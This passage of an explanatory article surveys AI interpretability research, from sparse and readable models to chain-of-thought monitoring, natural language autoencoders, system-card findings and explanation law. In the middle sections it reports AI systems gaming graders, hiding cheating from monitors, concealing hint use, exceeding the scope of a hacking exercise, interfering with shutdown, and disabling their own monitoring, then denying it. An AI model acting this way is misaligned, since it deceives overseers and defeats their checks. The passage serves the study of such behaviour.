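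By 2026 Rudin and her collaborators had also proved that simple models will match complicated ones under fairly general conditions when the data are noisy. A small example shows part of the reason. Suppose that, without noise, a complicated model would predict outcomes correctly for 90% of people and a simple one for 85%. If chance reverses 30% of the outcomes, the complicated model's accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%, and the simple model's falls to 64%. With 1,000 test cases, each figure has a typical error of about 1.5 points, so a two-point gap is easy to miss. Noise also makes it harder for the complicated model to learn its extra detail.

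Rudin uses the term "Rashomon set", after the Japanese film, for the set of models that fit a dataset about equally well. A larger set is more likely to contain a simple model. In the interview, she applies the argument to loan decisions, criminal risk and many healthcare problems, where outcomes depend heavily on unrecorded events.

This argument is much weaker for photographs. Chance plays little part in whether a picture shows a leopard, so a complicated model has more real structure to learn. Rudin claims a different kind of success with images, using her group's networks, which compare patches of a photograph with patches of training images. In one example from Rudin (2021), a patch has a similarity score of 2.452 to part of a red-cockaded woodpecker. The network multiplies this score by a weight of 1.046 to give that species 2.565 points, and other patches raise the total to 16.886.

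On a standard set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird, ordinary networks scored between 74.6% and 82.3%, and the readable versions scored between 76.1% and 80.2%. Combining several readable networks gave 84.8%. Rudin concludes that an interpretable model can equal a black box even in computer vision. The figures roughly support this for birds, although the best single black box was about two points ahead of the best single readable network, and combining black boxes would probably have improved their score too. Also, only the last step is readable, because the network still computes its similarity scores with ordinary convolutional layers. A viewer can see that two patches are similar but may not know whether the network matched their colour, shape or something else.

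The answer depends largely on what "interpretable" means. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and her co-authors find no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they say there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, meaning the use of very few inputs or rules. Rudin often recommends sparsity as a measure of interpretability for tabular data. A model small enough to fit on an index card will therefore usually lose some accuracy, but she has shown that for many tabular datasets the loss is too small to matter. In slides for a talk at the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, Rudin makes separate claims about tabular data and computer vision, neither of which covers models that write text.

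### The price of a readable language model

OpenAI tested the trade-off on language models in November 2025. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the most extreme cases. Each neuron took input from only a few numbers, so a person could follow the connections.

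One task was to close quoted text in Python code, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, whether single or double. Gao's team traced the whole computation. The model records the position of the opening mark and whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses that position to copy the type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. Across a set of similarly simple tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

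A sparse model needed between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because AI chips are built for matrices full of nonzero numbers. By the rule used earlier to convert an autoencoder's loss into training compute, a developer with a fixed budget who switched to sparse models would see the loss rise by about 26% to 41%. This is a much larger drop in performance than any Caruana or Rudin found with tabular data.

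Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models offered better combinations of capability and interpretability, so the trade-off is not fixed. But they could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and commercial language models have hundreds of billions. Their study is the clearest measurement so far of this trade-off in language models, but it covers only one method, and other methods may sacrifice less. The models were also designed to be interpretable, whereas most researchers who study circuits try to explain ordinary models after training.

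### What happens as networks grow

Chris Olah suggested that interpretability falls and rises as neural networks improve, whereas people often assume that bigger networks, which are usually more accurate, are simply more opaque. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described Olah's view in a November 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In this view, very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat better models are harder because they have learned confused versions of the concepts people use. As models approach human ability, their concepts become crisp and interpretation gets easier again. Beyond human ability, it may get harder because the models use concepts that people don't have.

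Olah offered this as a conjecture, and it is hard to test because nobody knows in advance where on the curve a given network should lie. If a larger network turns out to be harder to understand, a researcher can say either that it has not yet reached the crisp stage or that it has already passed it.

Roland Zimmermann and colleagues studied this most carefully in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Like Borowski's team, they asked people to predict which images would excite a unit. They collected over 120,000 answers about 767 units in nine image networks, which varied widely in size and amount of training data.

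Neither larger networks nor more training data made the units easier to understand. None of the nine networks did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and the newest designs seemed to do slightly worse. This suggests that nearly a decade of progress in vision models did not make them more interpretable. But the networks differed in design as well as size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. It also covered only single units, and a network could represent a clear concept across many units.

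GoogLeNet's good result can be consistent with Cammarata's later claim that hardly any neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret, because Zimmermann's team sampled units from many layers and people can pass this kind of test on a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata's own retrained networks are a cleaner comparison because they shared a design while covering a 300-fold range of sizes. Size changed how broad a neuron's concept was more than it changed whether people could name it. However, Cammarata himself judged which neurons were easy to interpret, while Zimmermann's participants had no stake in the outcome.

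The widest comparison of language model sizes comes from the 23-model study that repeated Goodfire's test of how many neurons a model needs. The study is a forum post from 28 November 2026 that few people have reviewed, so its figures are provisional. inneratom-ai found that, with the same 2.9% rise in loss as in Goodfire's test, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest Google Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each piece of text.

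| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per piece of text | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In every family in this study, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the model did, so larger models rely on a smaller share of their neurons at any moment. But the total still grew, which leaves more to read for anyone who wants to examine every neuron that mattered. At one minute per neuron, a single piece of text would take about six working weeks for the smallest Gemma model and more than two years for the largest.

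Explaining any one answer takes less work than that comparison suggests, because these counts cover everything the model needs to predict text almost as well as before. A circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller. inneratom-ai credits Transluce, a research organisation, with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful.

The study raises another doubt about mixture-of-experts models, the type Goodfire tested. Their neurons look unusually selective, but only on the text the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same text with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity may therefore come from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not run this check on Goodfire's own model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the word being processed.

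### Learning from a stronger player

The last part of Olah's curve concerns networks that surpass people. Board games are useful for studying such networks because programs have played them better than any human for years and anyone can check whether a move was good. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from.

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has turned from explaining networks to teaching people the ideas that networks have learned. In a 2023 study, Lisa Schut, Kim and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separated the lines of play it selected from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if another network could learn the corresponding idea from examples and the idea seemed to be missing from human games. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas,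 studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the players' comments suggested some explicit understanding of the ideas, but that it is hard to judge how complete it was. The experiment also had only four players, and practice alone may explain part of their gain. Still, it tests whether a person can use what researchers found inside a network, which most interpretability research does not do. The players learned the ideas from positions, so nobody had to put them into words.

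The evidence from Go is less clear. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported that professional players made better decisions and more novel moves after superhuman programs appeared. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who trains with these programs, disputes this in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), arguing that the study's own data show that AI has had minimal impact on human performance. Even a clear improvement would not prove that players understood the programs, since a player can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they are good.

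Science is a harder case than either game. Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists cannot understand. He considers this unacceptable because the aim of physics is to understand. He thinks other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. According to Newsroom America, Kim's method may not transfer easily because science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Unlike a grandmaster, who only has to find the right move, a physicist also has to explain to colleagues why the answer is right.

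## What developers can find out about the models they deploy

Researchers have traced computations in detail mostly in models too small to sell. A company about to release a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, is more concerned with whether the model behaves well only because it recognises a test, and whether training gave it a motive that nobody intended. The company can look for answers in the text the model writes while it works, or in the model's activations.

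### Reading the model's reasoning

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. In 2022 Google researchers reported that prompting models to write one made them much better at arithmetic and logic puzzles. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to write very long ones.

Chains of thought looked like an end to opacity because of how transformers work. A model runs its layers once for each token, or piece of text, it writes, so a model with 60 layers can carry out only about 60 computational steps in a row before it has to write something. For a longer computation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The chain of thought is therefore part of the computation for a hard enough problem, and anyone who reads English can follow it. But a model can also do a lot of computation inside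 its layers, and training that rewards right answers doesn't require the text to mention everything that affected them.

In 2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Miles Turpin and colleagues, showed that a model's explanation can leave out what most influenced its answer. The team gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a bias built into the prompt. In some tests, the right answer to every worked example was (A), and in others the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points, yet only one of the 426 explanations that the team read for biased answers mentioned the bias. The others argued for the answer on its merits. When asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence, one model normally recognised it as football. With the bias in the prompt, it wrote that "the eighteen" was probably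 a yard line in American football and called the sentence implausible.

Those models had no special training in reasoning, but in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two that did. They added a hint to each question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and looked only at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. In another experiment, the team trained models with rewards for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers over 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

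Chains of thought often don't give a complete account of how a model reached its answer, but this is a weaker objection to using them as a warning system. A model can follow a hint in its prompt without writing anything down, whereas Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in July 2025 that the dangerous cases are plans with many steps. They found that models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor when tasks were too hard to do without writing it down. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported that a monitor that read a coding agent's chain of thought caught 95% of its systematic cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the agent's actions and output.

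Baker's team then penalised the agent during training whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. The agent kept cheating but stopped writing about it. This result is a large part of why more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere described chain-of-thought monitoring as a "new and fragile opportunity" in a July 2025 paper. Developers could lose this opportunity by training models to produce nicer-looking reasoning, or by adopting designs that reason in activations instead of text. The researchers asked developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning and to consider this when deciding how to train them.

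*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how someone who reads only a newer model's text can miss the reason for its answer. Claude Opus 4.6 always picks an odd number when a user asks for one. When its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it nearly always picked an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

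### The planted motive

To find out whether looking inside a model helps with such cases, researchers need a model whose hidden behavior they already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one for an exercise they published in March 2025. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

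Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all discovered that it was optimizing for high scores from reward models. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not discover this.

This was encouraging, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Later work with automated auditors strengthened this doubt. The auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model and failed with one trained without the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for documents that revealed the hidden motive. A company auditing a real model may have no such documents to find, and it doesn't know in advance whether the model has a hidden motive.

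### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, which Fraser-Taliente's team introduced in May 2026, explain an activation in ordinary sentences. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a list of features that someone must then interpret. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first receives one activation, h, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation from them. Its attempt is ĥ, and training adjusts both copies to reduce

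loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

The team reports the result as the share of variance explained:

1 − loss ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a copy that always guessed the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1.

This loss does not reward true or even readable sentences. In early experiments, some pairs of copies began to produce garbled text that still reconstructed activations well. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

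The best evidence for the method comes from cases the team could check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the question, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English text. These explanations led the team to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The team looked for such examples and found them.

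The team could also edit an explanation and convert the edit back into a change in the model's activations. Opus 4.6 tends to finish a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". When the team replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse, the model switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The edit in the odd-number test is more convincing because it never told the model to write an odd number. It only changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and the model picked odd numbers much more often.

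Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in the auditing exercise, automated auditors with an NLA identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. At a success rate of 13%, ten independent attempts would have about a 75% chance of finding the motive at least once. But most of the ten reports would be wrong, and the company would need some way to recognise the right one.

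The choice of layer helped too. Fraser-Taliente's team trained this NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. Someone looking for an unknown motive would not have such earlier findings to help them choose the right layer.

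### When the explanations are false

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the text. On a passage about Korean history, the NLA for Opus 4.6 cited a specific historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions in the text were more likely to be true. The team therefore reads the explanations for repeated themes and tries to confirm them in other ways. Readers can catch false claims about the text by rereading it, but they can't check claims about the model's motives that way.

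*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an outside test of how well the reconstruction score indicates that an NLA's explanations are true. The researchers trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They started one in the usual way and started another by training it on deliberately false statements about each passage. If accurate reconstruction required true explanations, further training should have corrected the second NLA's explanations or left it with a poor score.

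| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims that fit the text, before main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims that fit the text, after main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well, although 99.3% of its claims did not fit the text. Training also made the ordinary NLA's explanations less accurate. This may be partly because most explanations end with a paragraph about the passage's last word, which even the false ones usually quoted correctly. An NLA trained on the last paragraph alone reached 0.67.

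The test used a small, old model and less data than Anthropic had used. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 gave much more accurate explanations. According to the outside researchers' account of Anthropic's figures, 64% of its claims about themes fitted the text, compared with 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. But its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61. A developer therefore cannot use the score to decide whether to believe an explanation, and has to rely on checks like the Russian training data and the edited reward.

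The method also uses one opaque model to explain another. A sparse autoencoder applies a simple formula to the activation, but the copy that writes NLA explanations is a full language model and could add inferences of its own. Fraser-Taliente and his colleagues call this their main worry about faithfulness. They also acknowledge that an NLA describes what an activation contains but doesn't show what algorithm produced it.

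The computation required limits how much of a model's work anyone can read this way. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so explaining a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million. The team considers a full reading impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens, and many real tasks for AI agents exceed that length.

### The words a model is ready to use

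Two months later, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a cheaper and more mechanical way to read activations. They wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation h in one layer would change the final layer's numbers, at the same position in the text and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these slopes. The team averaged it over positions and over 1,000 passages:

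J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

U is the table the model uses to turn its final numbers into a score for every word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The slopes are averaged over many passages to show what an activation tends to make the model write. A slope from one passage would mostly reflect what the model was about to write there.

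The lens gives every word in the vocabulary a direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. They think it works like the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain, a small shared store that many processes can read from. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space's contents to a plan that a person can describe, and the rest of the model's processing to the circuits that keep a person upright.

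In one experiment, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of this appeared in the copied sentence, so a monitor that read only the text could not have detected the reasoning.

In another experiment, the team tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of an activation. The model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The team built a representation of each candidate by a separate method and split it into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. They rescaled both parts to the same size and used each to replace the model's choice. The new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the J-space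 part and in 5% with the remainder.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the result is less surprising than it looks, because they built the lens from effects on words, so the directions it picks out should change what the model says. The arithmetic and the later experiments on reasoning matter more, since nothing in the lens's design ensured that it would show intermediate steps the model never wrote. With its J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and interpret its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an intervention on "Spanish" that disrupted the model's ability to report and reason about the language but left its automatic processing of it intact. The article also reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.

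The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the findings with an Anthropic researcher while the paper reporting them was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Gurnee's team takes no position on whether the model has experiences, and reading its activations doesn't depend on the answer.

For a developer, the lens's main limitation is that it misses much of what happens in the model. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations. The sport experiment shows that variance is a poor measure of importance, but the rest still does most of the model's automatic processing. In about the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise. It also covers only concepts that correspond to a single piece of text, though the paper describes extensions to longer phrases.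 If "secretly" appears in the lens, as it did in a model that the researchers knew would write malicious code, the developer has good reason to investigate, but a developer learns much less from its absence.

### What system cards report

Developers publish system cards, long reports on testing, with their new models. Anthropic has made the most use of interpretability in them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on monitoring the model's activations during training. In one case, the task forbade macros (shortcuts in code), but the model used one and added a line stating that it had not. NLA explanations described the line as a trick to mislead the grader, although the model's text contained no such reasoning.

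In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Behavioural tests alone would have trouble distinguishing this from an honest mistake. But the warning Templeton's team gave about deception features applies here too. A representation of wrongdoing may be active because the situation resembles wrongdoing, without being part of the reason for the action.

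Most attention has gone to whether models recognise tests. In one Anthropic simulation, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds material it could use for blackmail. A model that behaves well because it suspects a simulation might behave differently in a real case. Anthropic reported that in a test of destructive coding, Opus 4.6 never wrote about being tested, but NLA explanations showed awareness of it in 16% of transcripts. They also showed this awareness on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% in ordinary use of Claude.

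To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned a test. If one explanation in 1,000 mentions a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts will be wrongly counted as aware. Using a collection of real coding sessions, the team estimated this error at 4% of transcripts. The 16% and 26% figures are well above that, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. As expected, the measure fell when the researchers made test questions more realistic and rose when they artificially strengthened the model's representation of being tested.

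In one case, the blackmail simulation, reading the transcripts revealed the model's suspicions more often than the NLA did. The NLA was run on 50 random tokens from each reply of several thousand, and these often missed the relevant passage.

Evaluation awareness seems to have affected a growing share of transcripts from safety audits. In work for the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, versions of one model that Anthropic introduced on 9 November 2026, an automated investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from a safety audit, and a judge model scored them out of 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the transcripts reached this score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for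 Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This objection is serious because readers of the card cannot tell how far to discount the model's good results.

One outside experiment suggests that some models may cheat less when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. If other tests worked like this one, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its cheating by a factor of about five. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single environment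 and calls it very tentative.

During training, Fable 5 also showed hidden awareness of being graded, according to the Fable 5 card as cited by Digital Applied (2026), a company blog. This awareness appeared in about 24% of episodes in coding environments where the model had good opportunities to trick the grader. In 6% of episodes, the model actively tried to exploit the grader. It almost never wrote about this, and the effect was mainly on how it presented its work, not on the code.

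Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models did better because training improved them or because they recognised the test. The newer models would be safer in use only if training had improved them. In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

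OpenAI has relied more on chains of thought. For its GPT-5 system card, in August 2025, it ran a monitor over the model's reasoning on conversations typical of ChatGPT and found signs of deception in 2.1% of responses, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3. Google DeepMind has used linear probes, a simpler tool that beat autoencoder features in its researchers' own earlier test. In January 2026 its researchers reported that probes were helping to detect misuse in the public version of Gemini. A probe can flag a dangerous request with little compute, but it doesn't explain what the model does with the request.

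### Two programmes

Researchers disagree about how the field should respond to results like these. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind set out one side in May 2025, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, but Nanda doubted that any current approach would be reliable enough to rule out deception in a very capable model. Existing tools miss part of what a model computes, so deception may be present even when a search finds none. He also doubted that tests of behaviour alone would be reliable enough, and recommended using several imperfect methods together.

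How much it helps to combine monitoring methods depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose one monitor misses 20% of deceptions and another misses 30%. If their failures are independent, both will miss only 6%. If the second misses every deception that the first misses, it adds nothing. Monitoring both chains of thought and activations is promising because a thought that a model leaves out of its text can still affect its activations. But a method that finds only concepts the model can put into words might miss some of the same deceptions as a monitor that reads the text.

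In December 2025, after DeepMind's disappointing results with autoencoders, Nanda and his colleagues described their new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They would start from a safety problem, measure progress on a concrete task and try the simplest method first. One of their examples was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested and checked whether the model behaved worse. The researchers did not need a complete list of the model's features to do this.

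Sometimes the simplest way to investigate a model's behavior is to read its chain of thought and change the prompt. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda did this after other researchers reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, which looked like self-preservation. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in this situation and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown did, the model stopped interfering.

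Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study of sparse models, defended the older goal of understanding networks completely in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. He argued that a mechanistic explanation is most valuable when two accounts of a model, one of which might be that it is scheming, predict the same outward behaviour. He compared having such an explanation to stepping through a faulty program with a debugger instead of printing a few of its values. He also disputed that the research effort was failing, since researchers were finding simpler and more faithful circuits than before.

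The evidence from 2026 supports Nanda's view of what is useful now. The tools that have found problems in frontier models are NLAs, the Jacobian lens, probes and plain reading, none of which gives a full account of a computation. Gao's sparse models are still far too small and costly to replace commercial ones. But the dispute over why newer models did better in the hacking exercise is the kind of case Gao described, since better training and recognition of the test could produce identical transcripts. An NLA explanation that mentions a test is some evidence of recognition, but it needs support from another source because NLAs make many false claims.

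### An incident without an explanation

In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

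OpenAI can inspect every weight in its own models, but it could say only what the agents had done, not why. An agent that misunderstood its instructions could take the same actions as one that saw the monitoring as an obstacle. The false denial doesn't show which explanation is right, because language models also give wrong accounts of their work when there is nothing to conceal.

A developer could try the method that worked on Gemini by stating plainly that the monitoring must stay on, then running the task again to see whether the behaviour stops. If the agent still weakened the monitoring, misunderstanding would be a much less likely explanation. If it stopped, the developer would also have to check that it had not done so because it recognised the second run as a test.

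## How governments and lobbyists have described opacity

OpenAI was free to admit that it had no satisfying explanation for what its agents did, but when a European bank lets a computer refuse someone a loan, the law entitles the applicant to information about how the computer decided. Such rules predate the worry about neural networks. A French law of 1978 let people know and contest the reasoning behind automated decisions about them, and an EU directive of 1995 let them ask for the "logic involved".

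### The right to an explanation

The EU kept that phrase in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied from May 2018. When a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most cases they can also contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Companies that break the regulation risk fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

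The regulation doesn't mention neural networks. Its drafters relied on decades of data protection law rather than evidence about machine learning, so they left open whether a company could comply while using a model that nobody could interpret.

In June 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman of the University of Oxford wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would in effect create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation should at least relate a model's inputs to its predictions, so that people could find out, for example, whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely. They saw this as a large challenge for industry and an opportunity for computer scientists.

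Six months later Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied that no such right existed. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, a part of the preamble that courts can use to interpret the law but that is not binding by itself. The European Parliament had wanted the words in the binding text, but the negotiators kept them out of it. Wachter and her co-authors took "logic involved" to mean how a system works in general. On that reading, a bank would have to tell applicants that it considers income and past defaults, but not why it turned a particular person down.

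The difference matters because a general description is easy to give for any network, even one that nobody can interpret. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected in 2017 that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it, for instance to contest the decision. Rudin worried that companies could undermine even a strong right to an explanation by giving poor ones, since nobody had defined what counted as a viable explanation.

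In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated credit check. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of a check by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets when it resisted explaining the result. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, because people cannot contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer gets to see.

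The law eventually matched Goodman and Flaxman's reading, though Wachter's team had good reason in 2016 to doubt that the text supported it.

The judges also suggested that the company could explain a decision by telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed something similar with Chris Russell in 2017, as a way to explain decisions without opening the black box. This is a better standard than an attribution score. In the AND and OR loan models from earlier, an applicant with a poor income and a poor credit rating scores −0.5 on each factor in both models, measured against someone with both in good order. But she would get the loan by improving either factor under OR, and would have to improve both under AND. The explanation the judges suggested would tell her whether improving one is enough.

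A company can work this out for any model, however opaque, by changing the inputs and running the model again. The ruling is practical because engineers could already supply what the court asked for, but complying with it does not show that anyone understands the model. The method works better for a credit check with twenty inputs than for a language model that reads a whole letter of application, because a letter has no obvious list of changes to try.

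### A committee that would have waited

In April 2018, a UK House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence said it was unacceptable to deploy any system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee said that thorough explanations were not yet possible for some systems, such as deep neural networks, and accepted that its requirement might delay their use for some purposes.

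The committee relied on written submissions and hearings with researchers, companies and campaigners. It distinguished technical transparency, such as access to the code, from explainability, and thought explainability would usually help citizens more. Its report was not binding, and the government replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter developers and that transparency might be prohibitively difficult in deep learning.

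The committee's facts were up to date. LIME and SHAP already existed, but neither gave a full explanation, and Adebayo's team published its tests of saliency maps only later that year. The committee's standard was weaker, because a "full and satisfactory" explanation could mean anything from a list of the main factors to a complete account of the computation, which no large network has ever provided. That December, Hinton criticized rules like this one, warning that compulsory explanations would be a "complete disaster".

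Researchers who advised policymakers two years later were less demanding. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says there was no consensus on what interpretability means, and recommends funding research that would help auditors. It predicts that some uses of AI will eventually depend on whether developers can give auditors adequate intuition about a model's behaviour. It also counts attribution for image models among the best-developed areas of the field. Attribution was among the most studied areas, but several popular methods had by then failed the randomisation test.

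### What the AI Act asks for

The European Commission cited opacity as a reason to regulate AI in a 2020 white paper and again when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. It argued that when nobody can see how a system reached a decision, it is hard to check whether the decision broke the law. This argument about enforcement applies whether the opacity comes from secrecy or complexity.

The Act became law in August 2024. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing, it contains three rules that bear on opacity:

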